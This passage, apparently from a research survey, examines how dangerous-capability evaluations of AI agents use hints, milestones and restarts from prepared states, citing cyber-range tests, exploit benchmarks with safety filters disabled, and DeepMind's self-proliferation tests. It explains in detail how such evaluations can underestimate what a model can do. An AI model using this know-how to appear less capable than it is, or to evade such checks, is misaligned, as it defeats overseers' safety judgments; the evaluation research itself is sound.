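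The 56.1% is also a poor measure of progress since 2024, when o1-preview averaged 46.8%. Zhang and colleagues scored each challenge and averaged the scores, while Mayoral-Vilches counted all the questions together, which gives more weight to challenges with many questions. The later agents could also read far more text. Comparing the two percentages understates how much models have improved at solving whole challenges. With three attempts at each, the best unguided result in 2024 was 20%, and the strongest models now solve over 80%, though with a much larger budget and on 33 challenges instead of 40.

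Mayoral-Vilches chose the small budget because the most capable models were solving too many whole challenges for the results to distinguish between them, and describes each score as a floor. Like AISI's low token limit, the small budget suits comparisons between models, but the whole-challenge result matters more for an argument that a model is unable to do something.

### Plans and partial solutions

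Cybench compares two amounts of help, none and a full sequence of questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test with three. OpenAI built two cyber ranges. Online Retailer imitated the network of a small online shop, where the agent had to move between several systems to reach sensitive files in cloud storage. Privilege Escalation was deliberately easier and had only two machines. The agent attempted each range in three versions:

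- In the normal version, it received the goal and a login key.
- In the version with hints, it received a rough plan for reaching the goal.
- In the version with solver code, it received part of a program that solves the range.

OpenAI ran each version of Online Retailer 30 times and each version of Privilege Escalation 16 times. It tested o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT Agent's browsing for this comparison. None of the three solved either range in the normal version or with hints, but all three solved both with high accuracy when given solver code.

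The contrast is even stronger than it looks, because OpenAI measured the chance that a single attempt succeeds for the version with solver code, but the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds for the other two.

OpenAI also tracked milestones, which show that the plan did help. Without it, the models found two of the servers on the shop's network and rarely got further. With it, they reliably found the login page and the right username and password, but could not find a way to run their own commands on the server.

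With the plan, the models knew the route but got stuck on a step that required them to find and exploit a specific weakness, which suggests they lacked domain competence there. Their success with solver code fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because part of a working program supplies missing knowledge and also shortens the job, leaving the agent less to plan, remember and correct. OpenAI could have separated these effects better by explaining only the missing technique and leaving all the work to the agent.

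OpenAI calls the milestones a rough measure of progress, and left out some necessary ones because they were hard to detect. Some that it included could be misleading. For example, ChatGPT Agent identified the web server's username more often than the other models did. This would normally mean that it had broken into another server where the login details were stored, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed the name by trying many possibilities. An evaluator who relied on this milestone would think the agent needed help only with later steps.

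All four models compared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) passed both of the original ranges. The oldest of the four, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has a system card from November 2025, only four months after ChatGPT Agent's. The 2026 card covers 15 ranges, of which GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. It counts one success in 16 trials as a pass and doesn't report separate results for hints or solver code.

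OpenAI still used hints to investigate particular failures. In a range called Binary Exploitation, the agent has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it operates, and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models solved this only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses the attack required. GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without them. The earlier models could evidently do the rest of the task, so their failure without the hint was weak evidence that they were far from succeeding.

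### What different hints give away

Hints can direct the agent's attention, give it a plan, supply knowledge, or do part of its work. The difference matters because each removes a different demand of the task:

| Kind of help | Example | What the agent no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A Cybench question names the file that contains a flaw | Search for the right place | Understand the flaw and use it |
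| Plan | OpenAI's rough plan for reaching the goal | Choose the steps and their order | Carry out each step |
| Knowledge | The memory addresses for Binary Exploitation | Work out a difficult fact | Fit the fact into a working attack |
| Finished work | OpenAI's partial solver code | Do part of the task | Complete the code and run it |

Of the two imaginary agents in the opening section, one rarely recognised the software flaw and the other went wrong only when it had to do all the steps in sequence. A knowledge hint explaining the flaw would help the first agent but do almost nothing for the second. A checklist that tracked finished steps might help the second agent a great deal, but the first would still be stuck. Trying both hints on both agents would reveal this difference, which isn't visible in their end-to-end scores.

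Real hints rarely provide only one kind of help. A plan that tells the agent to go through the login page also reveals that the page has a weakness, so it adds knowledge and directs the agent's attention. Even the memory addresses revealed which program to attack. If a plan raises an agent's success rate, evaluators should check what else it contained before blaming the earlier failures on poor planning. For example, they could try a plan that lists the same stages but omits anything specific to the target.

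A hint that fails is also hard to interpret. The models needed the plan OpenAI gave them, but they then ran into another obstacle and never finished a run. Their failure with the plan therefore doesn't show that they could already plan well without it. Evaluators who test hints one at a time and look only at finished runs will miss every weakness that occurs together with another. Milestones and testing hints in combination both help reveal these weaknesses.

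The instructions for a task can contain hints too. OpenAI points out that a capture-the-flag exercise may tell the solver to analyse a certain program, whereas in Binary Exploitation the agent has to realise that there is a program worth analysing. CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in real web applications, has two versions of its instructions. One describes the flaw that the agent should exploit, and the other describes only what the agent should achieve. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% even though OpenAI used the version that doesn't describe the flaw and withheld the applications' source code.

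Whether the test should include a description of the flaw depends on the safety claim. An attacker exploiting a published flaw can give the agent a description of it, so withholding the description would make the test too hard. Including it would make the test too easy if the claim is about attackers looking for unknown flaws.

Some help gives the agent no information about the task. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, which often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Irregular then resumed the run and made the agent continue. This supplied only persistence, which is part of long-horizon execution. A scaffold could do this automatically, so it would be unreasonable to count the agent as incapable because it stopped early. At the other extreme, an expert who picks the best of several model outputs at every step supplies judgement throughout the task.

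### How much help an agent needs

Sorting hints by kind leaves open how much help an agent needs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. For each question, the researchers have a correct solution path. They show the agent the opening part of the path and let it do the rest. The minimum hint rate is the smallest share of the path that makes the agent succeed often enough:

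minimum hint rate = the smallest h, from 0 to 1, for which P(success | the first h of the path) ≥ target

The researchers set the target at 0.9 and used ten runs. If an agent needed to see at least the first 6 steps of a 20-step solution to reach that target, its minimum hint rate would be 0.3. A lower rate means the agent needs less help.

Minimum hint rates can separate agents that nearly always fail when they work alone. On 50 especially hard questions, AgentFounder-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each had a success rate of 4% and WebSailor-V2-30B had 2%, a difference of one question. The average minimum hint rates were 0.22 for AgentFounder, 0.28 for WebSailor and 0.35 for DeepSeek.

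DeepSeek's result is surprising because the agent had the highest success rate of the open agents on the benchmark's 500 main questions, at 65.8%, compared with 60.1% for AgentFounder. If the hint rates are reliable, evaluators can't judge how close an agent is to solving harder questions from its success on ordinary ones. That would matter for an inability argument, because two models may both score near zero on a proxy task even though one of them needs only a short introduction to complete it.

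Chen and colleagues did not test harmful-task proxies, and the method would need changes before it could work on them. Reading the first half of a research solution gives an agent the information it needs to continue, but reading how to break into a machine does not give it access to that machine. The agent would have to carry out those steps itself, or the evaluators would have to start it from a state where they were already done.

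The choice of target can also matter more than the agent's ability. Take the agent in the four-step example, with success rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and suppose that a hint guarantees the success of every step it covers:

| Steps covered by the hint | Share of the solution | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | 0.75 | 70% |
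| All 4 | 1 | 100% |

The minimum hint rate is 0.5 with a target of 0.5, but it rises to 1, the worst possible score, with a target of 0.9, because the agent passes even the last step only 70% of the time. A 56% chance may be enough for an attacker who can try several times, so a high target can make a dangerous agent look as if it needs the whole solution.

Ten runs are also too few to establish a success rate of 0.9 with much confidence. An agent whose true rate is 0.8 will succeed in at least nine of ten runs about 38% of the time. If evaluators keep lengthening the hint until the agent first appears to reach the target, some agents will reach it early by luck, and their measured hint rates will be too low.

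A hint rate also gives every step equal weight, as a simple count of milestones does. If the hardest discovery comes at the beginning, a hint that covers a tenth of the solution may remove most of the difficulty. If it comes at the end, an agent that could do everything else alone may still need nearly the whole solution as a hint. The opening of a correct solution also directs the agent's attention and gives it both a plan and knowledge, so two agents with the same hint rate may have needed help for different reasons.

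## How is an agent started from a correct intermediate state?

If an agent is still stuck before a later milestone after getting hints, evaluators can start it at that milestone from a prepared state, as many times as they need.

### What evaluators have to restore

In the four-step example, an agent that reaches the last step has gained access to a protected machine and must retrieve a file from it. Besides files, its state at that point may include a running program that holds its connection open, a password or login session, a record of what it has tried, and only part of its original budget. If evaluators restore the files but forget the login session, the agent may fail the last step even if it is good at retrieving files.

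Files and running programs also have to be restored from the same moment. As Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*, if only the files go back to an earlier point, a running program still has contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If only the program goes back, it works on files that have changed since. Some widely used coding agents reset their files without saving running programs. Replaying every earlier action would recover both, but slowly. In one system that Dong and colleagues measured, a restore took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating actions. Their own software saves only what has changed and usually restores it in about 2 milliseconds. Replay is also a problem for evaluators because an action that depends on timing or chance may turn out differently the second time.

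Saved permissions can expire before an agent is restarted. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that saves an agent's permissions and messages along with its other state. When the system copies a saved agent, it removes any expired or revoked permissions and reserves the copy's budget from the current parent process's budget. Removing these permissions is sensible security, but an evaluator who restores a week-old state this way may have to issue new credentials before the agent can continue.

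Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured what happens when only part of the state goes back. Their software saves the agent's workspace files and its context, which is the text the model can see. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point, taking with it a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. They tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks:

| What the agent got when it went back | Tasks completed |
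|---|---|
| Earlier files, earlier context and the note | 87.8% |
| Earlier files and the note, but not the earlier context | 65.9% |
| Earlier files and earlier context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Earlier context and the note, but not the earlier files | 43.9% |
| It never went back | 62.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than restoring neither. The context then had no record of the model's later changes, but the files still contained them.

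These agents were returning to their own earlier states after a mistake, so the percentages don't apply to states that evaluators prepare. But the same problem can also arise in prepared states. If the history an agent sees doesn't match the machine's actual state, the agent may fail a step it could otherwise pass, and the failure will look like inability.

Because the note helps so much, leftover notes are also a problem when evaluators run many trials from one prepared state. If one trial leaves its notes on the disk, the next agent can learn from them, so its attempt is no longer fresh.

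*AgentRewind* restores only the workspace files and the context, so it cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services. A cyber range may have 20 machines, and an agent may have changed several of them, so evaluators have to save all the machines together.

Evaluators also choose what history the agent starts with. They can give it an empty history and a description of the situation, an expert's commands presented as its own, or the real record of an earlier run. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, treat these choices as different experiments and ask evaluators to declare the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information they have revealed, and the budget for the step. Revealed information is easy to overlook. For example, telling an agent that its next job is to retrieve a file saves it from working out what to do next,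 so the run is partly guided.

The action budget can change the result just as much. DeepRed, the hacking benchmark, allowed 60 actions per run. An agent that used 45 to gain access would have 15 left for everything else. Starting it from the same point with 60 new actions shows whether it can do the next step, but not whether it could have done so in the original run.

### Where the correct state comes from

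Evaluators usually create the starting state by running an expert's golden solution up to a milestone and saving the result. They can do this for any milestone, including ones no model has reached, and every model then starts from the same state. Because the golden solution completes the task from that state, evaluators also know that the rest of the task is possible.

The weakness of this method is that the state reflects one person's way of solving the task. An agent that took a different valid route might have arrived with other files and tools, and Peng and colleagues point out that its work may not fit the checkpoint from the expert's solution. Preparing the states also takes skilled labour, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues leave out when they calculate how many trials an evaluator needs.

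A second source of correct intermediate states is the agent's own successful runs. Højmark and colleagues began each new trial from a randomly chosen run that had passed the earlier milestones, so the agent continues from work it could have produced. Always choosing the tidiest run would give the agent an unusually good start.

This method requires runs in which the agent has already reached the correct intermediate state. In the four-step example, the agent would recognise the flaw in about 18 of 100 end-to-end runs, which would give evaluators about 18 states from which to test the third step. If the agent never recognised the flaw, they would have none. This is a serious limitation for inability arguments, which concern models that fail. To test the steps after the first milestone that a model never passes, evaluators need a golden solution or a successful run by a stronger model.

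Evaluators can also give a fresh agent a written summary of the earlier work. Some systems already do this to make agents more reliable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one in which a manager keeps a record of the task, a fresh agent carries out each subtask, and an auditor checks the result before the manager updates the record. This raised the pass rate on the WeaveBench benchmark from 51.8% to 80.7% with the same underlying model. The gain may come from the manager and the auditor as much as from the fresh start. Still, a fresh agent with a good summary may do better than one that has carried its own long history through the task.

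An agent that fails after reading an evaluator's summary may have ignored it, even if the summary was correct. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares several ways of telling agents which steps of a task are done, blocked or cancelled. When the models did not reason before each turn, an accurate checklist did not reliably help, and agents did better with an unverified list they had written themselves. The differences between methods were smaller in the one large model tested with reasoning before each turn.

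A summary also cannot replace the work it describes. In one method that Zhuang and colleagues compared, the agent restarted the whole task after each failure, with notes from its earlier attempts. This method succeeded more often than continuing from the failed attempt on the 82 engineering tasks, but less often on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (70.8% against 78.7%). In one task the agent restarted 26 times, lost its earlier repairs each time, and never finished. To test a later milestone, evaluators have to supply the completed work along with the summary.

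### Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used restarts to test for self-proliferation, which includes abilities like setting up computing infrastructure and acquiring resources. They divided each task into milestones in a fixed order and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at each milestone.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones in the task "Implement paper". Without restarts from correct intermediate states, a model that never passed the first milestone would have produced no evidence about the other three.

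In each prepared state, all the steps before one milestone are already completed, and the agent has to complete that milestone. The first milestone has no earlier steps, so the ten runs at that milestone began where any unaided run would. If the first milestone is necessary for the task, those runs were also ten failed attempts at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give no separate end-to-end result for comparison.

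When a model could not solve a task even from prepared states, the DeepMind researchers had an expert guide the run. The model generated several possible next actions, ranked by the probability it assigned to each, and the expert chose the highest-ranked one that seemed likely to make progress.

Højmark and colleagues later tried the milestone method on ten harmless tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The models ran code and solved logic and mathematics questions, submitting answers at certain points to show that they had passed a milestone. The researchers ran each task end to end 100 times and each milestone 100 times to compare the two directly. The scores are now of little interest because the models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but evaluators of current models could use the same design.

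### Starting partway through an expert's solution

*SUPER* (2024) presents a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that tests whether agents can get published research code to run. Hired experts solved 45 tasks in notebooks, which divide code into blocks called cells. The researchers then removed the cells that dealt with one difficulty, such as making code written for a graphics card run without one. They ran other cells that did not depend on the missing part and gave the agent a description of the remaining work. The agent saw the completed cells as if they were its own earlier actions.

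This produced 152 sub-problems. Each one omits most of the expert's other work, and the agent must do the missing work to reach a stated goal, such as finishing a training run. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, scored 46.1% on the sub-problems and 16.3% on the whole tasks, which it attempted unaided.

The two scores differ for more reasons than the starting point. A sub-problem's description often identifies a difficulty that an unaided agent would have to notice for itself. The agent could also read up to 400,000 tokens on a sub-problem, two-thirds of the 600,000 allowed for a whole task, although the average task produced more than three sub-problems.

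The agent's scores varied widely by type of sub-problem, which the 16.3% figure does not show. It scored 73% on making code run without a graphics card and 61% on fixing other errors, but only 27% on preparing data. It did best when an error message identified the problem, and much worse when it had to read unfamiliar code to work out what to change.

Prepared states were easier to build in *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) because everything the agent needed was text. The benchmark has 80 scientific programming problems, divided into 338 subproblems, each requiring one function. For the earlier functions, evaluators can supply either golden solutions, which limit the test to the current subproblem, or the model's own answers, which carry over any mistakes it made.

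In their standard test, Tian and colleagues had each model build on its own earlier answers and gave it no scientific background. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the whole problems. They then gave three models golden solutions to earlier subproblems and plotted the success rate against the number of solutions supplied. The rate generally rose up to nine solutions, with a dip at seven, and then fell.

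That rise doesn't show how much a golden solution helps on a given subproblem. A model can receive five earlier solutions only from the sixth subproblem onward, so different points on the curve involve different subproblems. The solutions also serve as worked examples. A better test would give each model the same subproblem twice, once with the golden solutions and once with its own earlier answers.

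The 2024 scores are far out of date, and faults in the benchmark also made models look weaker than they were. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 could make the tests reject a correct solution, and 33 were wrong golden answers. After corrections, the share of subproblems solved by twelve recent models rose from between 45% and 60% to between 84% and 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.2% of the whole problems, up from 23.4%.

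Mistakes like these are especially harmful in a test built on prepared states. A wrong golden solution can make a correct answer fail at its own step, and every later step then starts from faulty work. An evaluator who trusted the solution would underestimate the model's ability, which is the dangerous error in an inability argument. Running the golden solution through the tests, as *SUPER* did three times, catches faults in the setup but not errors that the solution and the tests share. Most of the defects that lowered scores in *SciCode* took specialist knowledge to recognise.

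### Newer tests on a changing codebase

Recent programming benchmarks use restarts to study how agents cope with their own earlier work. *ChainSWE* (2026) gives an agent a series of bugs to fix in the same software, in three versions:

- In the first version, each bug begins from the correct code in the project's real history.
- In the second, the agent works on code that contains its own earlier fixes, but its conversation starts afresh with each bug.
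- In the third, it keeps both its earlier fixes and the record of how it made them.

In the first version, the agent fixes the current bug without the consequences of its earlier mistakes. In the other two, it works through the same series unaided, so the results can be compared directly. According to Peng and colleagues, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed from correct code. Comparing the second and third versions shows the effect of the conversation history.

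*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a similar contrast with larger pieces of work. Programming tests usually reset the environment after every task, but this benchmark has the agent keep building on one codebase, where completing earlier tasks unlocks new ones. Peng and colleagues report scores of roughly 80% or more when agents attempted each milestone from a correct starting point, and a best score of 38% when agents worked continuously.

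In a third benchmark, *EvoArena* (2026), the evaluators apply the project's own update after every step, whatever the agent produced, so that errors in one step do not carry over into the code for the next. Each step then involves one localised change. The benchmark has no comparison run in which the agent continues from its own accumulated code. Agents with a memory may also remember their own attempt while looking at the project's version, and this kind of mismatch between history and files did great harm in the *AgentRewind* experiment.

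### From a known flaw to a working attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent partway through a cyberattack, with the flaw already found. The agent receives a program's source code, a description of a real flaw in it, and an input that triggers the flaw, often crashing the program. It must use these to build an attack that runs unauthorised code, and prove success by capturing a hidden string. The benchmark has 898 tasks, covering ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers, and the Linux kernel. All the flaws have since been fixed.

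With this design, the agent doesn't have to find a flaw or learn how to trigger it. It still has to get from triggering the flaw to running its own code, which may take a long series of steps. The test ends when that code runs, so it also leaves out whatever an attacker would do next.

Many of the starting inputs come from automated bug-finding tools or people's bug reports. Where no triggering input existed, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and checked it by hand. For some kernel tasks, they took a complete attack written by a person and cut it down to the part that triggers the flaw. Starting from that part is close to starting partway through a golden solution.

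For many of the other tasks, however, no one has produced a complete attack. Some of these flaws may be impossible to exploit in the way the task requires, so an agent's failure may not reflect its ability. A golden solution, meaning a complete working attack, would show that the task is possible.

In the main test, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the programs' standard defences and the AI companies' safety filters turned off. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. These results are from May 2026 and are low estimates even for the models tested. In a longer test, Mythos Preview was still succeeding on more tasks after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped improving within the first 30 minutes.

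Wang and colleagues report no runs in which the agent had to find the flaw first, although their software lets evaluators separately withhold the flaw's description and the input that triggers it. Their results therefore don't show how much the prepared starting point helped.

The agents sometimes did the missing step anyway. Mythos Preview captured the hidden string in 226 tasks, but AI judges found that in 69 of them it had used a different flaw from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 captured the string in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them, according to the judges. The main score leaves those attacks out, which makes sense for measuring how serious a particular flaw is. But anyone making an inability argument should count them, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw the agent used.

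Even so, these attacks are weak evidence of what the agents could find unaided. The agents most often found the other flaw while studying the code around the one they had been given, so the starting point had already narrowed their search.

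## Do restarts separate domain competence from long-horizon execution?

Restarts only partly separate domain competence from long-horizon execution, because a restart changes several things at once, and some of them have little to do with how well the agent sustains a long task. An agent that regularly passes a step from a prepared state has the domain competence for that step, at least in that setting. If it still fails the whole task, poor long-horizon execution is the obvious explanation, but the other changes could also account for the difference.

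### What the gap contains

The quantity at issue is the difference between two success rates at the same step:

gap at step k = success rate from a prepared state − success rate from reached states

The second rate covers only runs in which the agent reached the step by its own actions. The gap should be zero at the first step because the starting points are the same.

The first agent in the four-step example has no gap at any step. The second passes each step 95% of the time from prepared states but finishes only 10% of its end-to-end runs. Its first step is unaffected, so its success rates on the other three steps in those runs must multiply to about 0.105 (0.10 ÷ 0.95). If the three rates are equal, each is about 47%, which leaves a gap of 48 points from the 95% rate on prepared states.

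It is tempting to read those 48 points as the cost of poor execution, but they could have at least four causes:

- The agent's earlier work may be untidy or incomplete, even if it passed the milestone.
- Its context contains its own mistakes, which may lead to more mistakes.
- Its history is long, while a restarted agent usually has a short one.
- The prepared state may contain information that the agent would otherwise have to find.

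The first three result from having done the earlier steps, but they need different remedies. For example, a better scaffold can shorten a history but can't easily repair bad work. The fourth is help from the evaluators. A fresh budget can also widen the gap. Selection tends to narrow it, because the runs that reach a late step are often the agent's better ones.

### Untidy or unfinished earlier work

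*ChainSWE*, the benchmark of successive bugs in one codebase, shows the gap growing with each step. These are GPT-5.5's results on its 97 three-bug series, averaged over three ways of managing the agent's context:

| Bug in the series | Fixed from correct code | Fixed from the agent's own earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

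The later bugs are no harder in themselves, since the agent's success rate rises on later bugs when it starts from correct code. The agent also began a new conversation for each bug, so mistakes in its context can't explain the fall. The fall came from the code it inherited. Where the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had usually changed too little, which was about nine times as common as changing too much.

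These figures probably overstate the gap for a cyberattack proxy. *ChainSWE* lets an agent continue after it fails to fix a bug, so many of the states the agent reaches include a milestone it never passed. In a cyberattack, an agent that fails to gain access to a machine usually can't go on to search it.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated unfinished work from work that was complete but possibly untidy. They took 100 series of three programming tasks from real projects and ran each later task twice, once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own, with a fresh session for every task. Across five coding systems and two models, agents solved the later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often from their own code than from the developers'. On the first task, where both versions began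 from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

The drop in the solve rate came almost entirely from unfinished earlier work. In 68% of the comparisons, the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier task, and the agent solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often. In the other 647 comparisons, its code passed every earlier test, and the drop was only 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1.

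If the same holds for harmful-task proxies, the effect of untidy work will depend on how strict the milestone checks are. Suppose an agent obtains a password but crashes a service it needs next, and the check covers only the password. The agent passes the milestone but is in a worse position than an agent starting from a prepared state. A stricter check would have detected the crash at that step.

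The programming tasks were small, with a typical developer fix changing 17 lines. Poor design in larger tasks may cause more problems later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), another benchmark of successive programming tasks, never replaces the agent's code with a reference solution, because doing so would break the link between early decisions and later problems.

Replacing an agent's work with a correct starting point can change which model looks stronger. On one project in *SWE-Milestone*, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher from correct starting points than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did when continuing from their own code. Comparing those scores without accounting for the different starting points would rank the models wrongly.

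Restarting an agent from flawed work also tests whether it notices earlier mistakes, which restarting from a correct state does not. An agent that handles the next step well may still miss such mistakes. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts coding agents from work that another agent submitted as complete but that still fails its tests. The new agent sees only the original request and the inherited files, so it has to discover that something is wrong.

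### Mistakes in the agent's context

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues isolates the effect of past mistakes particularly well, because the prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan. A model with 99% accuracy on each turn would still have an error-free total after 69 turns in half its attempts (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99). Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its share of error-free totals fell below half within 15 turns, so its per-turn accuracy dropped along the way.

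To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They graded only whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself count against it.

When Sinha and colleagues give a model an error-free history, any fall in accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the history. Any further fall as they add errors must come from the errors. Without reasoning, the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and greater model size didn't prevent this. The researchers call this decline self-conditioning, and removing the earlier history reduced it.

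Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Since most current agents reason before they act, past mistakes may explain less of the gap than the results from models that did not reason first suggest.

However, an agent on a real task often has to look back at its earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are judgments from logs, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

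A record of a mistake can also help an agent, because it shows what needs repair. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by changing an agent's history and its environment separately. One of their experiments used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with a shared database. They stopped an agent just after it had changed some data. They then varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the history reported that it had succeeded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination, for 1,040 runs in all:

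| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is there | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

The models did best when the history was accurate. They scored 17 points lower when it falsely recorded a success than when it correctly recorded the failure. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because the failure message also included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message had no matching statement about the database.

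Their other experiment began after an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the agent got 44% of the next few values right, down from 50%. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. Most of these runs reached their 24-step limit, so a higher limit might have changed the size of the effects.

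Evaluators who remove mistakes from an agent's history also need to repair the damage those mistakes did to the environment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) adds that a repaired history combined with a damaged environment may never occur in an ordinary run. To measure the full effect of a mistake, evaluators have to restart the agent from a point before the mistake, or change the history and the environment together.

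*ChainSWE* suggests that keeping the conversation matters little for current models on its tasks. When agents continued from their own code, keeping it raised the share of bugs they fixed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 benefited more, going from 42.2% to 46.8%, so the useful information in its conversation outweighed any harm from its past mistakes.

### Long histories and early conclusions

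A restart with a short history could help simply because the agent has less to read. In the running-total experiment, length alone barely harmed the largest models over 100 turns, but those turns were very short. An agent on a cyber range may have to search through millions of tokens of commands and results, or rely on a summary of them.

Shortening the history also causes problems. In *ChainSWE*, the success rate fell by 33% on average when agents worked from their own code instead of correct code and kept the full record of their work on the current bug. It fell by 40% when the scaffold summarised older parts of the record. *DeLoop* (2026) found that agents often repeat earlier actions even with their full history available, and do so more often when the history is compressed. A fresh agent has less to distract it, but it may also retry approaches that have already failed.

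*When to Forget* (2026) compares ways of handling a block of failed steps, such as keeping or compressing it, by continuing agents from the same saved state. The best treatment can differ between states even when the text of the block is identical. A single rule for cleaning histories may therefore help at one milestone and do harm at another.

Long histories also preserve the agent's earlier conclusions, including wrong ones. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) studied this on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8. Software checks which of 16 capabilities the agent has demonstrated on each task. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro for up to 2,000 turns. When the history became too long, the model summarised it and continued from the summary, while the files and programs stayed as they were.

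Some of the summaries included a judgment that a capability was impossible to achieve. DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of those cases, compared with 21.8% in runs on the same task without such a judgment. For MiMo, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. The judgments were therefore sometimes wrong, and they may have discouraged the agent from trying.

But these figures show only an association, since an agent may call a capability impossible because its run is already going badly. The comparison is also uneven. The researchers counted only successes after a judgment in one group, but successes at any time in the other. A run that achieves the capability early never has a reason to call it impossible, so it always falls into the second group. This would produce some difference even if the judgments did no harm.

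An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives slightly better evidence. Their method restarts the agent from a summary when it keeps trying to stop, and tells the model to record such judgments as unproven. On 21 of the tasks, DeepSeek demonstrated an average of 6.65 capabilities with the full method and 6.14 without that instruction. It reached the more advanced capabilities in 14 of 63 runs with the instruction and 10 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers call for controlled tests from comparable states.

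The effect of giving up is clearer. Under the benchmark's ordinary stopping rule, agents quit with budget left in over 90% of runs. When the scaffold prompted them to continue, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 capabilities and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. If evaluators compare a fresh agent with one that has already given up, some of the gap will come from the second agent's lack of persistence.

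### What a correct state gives away

A prepared state may make a step easier because it contains part of the answer. In the four-step example, an expert who gained access to the machine might have left behind a saved password that also opens the folder with the planted file. An agent that starts from this state can skip a search it would have needed to do if it had broken in itself.

A case from Højmark and colleagues shows that the source of a starting state can matter a lot, though it is hard to say why. In one of the ten harmless tasks they used to check the milestone method, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions appeared to be poor. When the researchers started the second milestone from solutions chosen at random from those seven, their estimate of the success rate for the whole task was too low. Starting from a golden solution gave an estimate of 4.3%,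 compared with a 1% success rate in end-to-end runs.

Dividing these figures by the 7% that passed the first milestone gives a rough estimate of how often agents completed the rest of the task, about 60% of the time from the golden solution and about 14% from their own solutions. The golden solution may have helped because it was free of defects or because it showed the agent how to proceed. This comparison can't distinguish between the two.

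The numbers are also less certain than they look. One success in 100 runs gives a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes the 4.3% estimate. The usual confidence interval for the low estimate is too narrow, because a hundred trials of the second milestone that start from only seven different solutions provide much less information than a hundred trials that each start from a different one.

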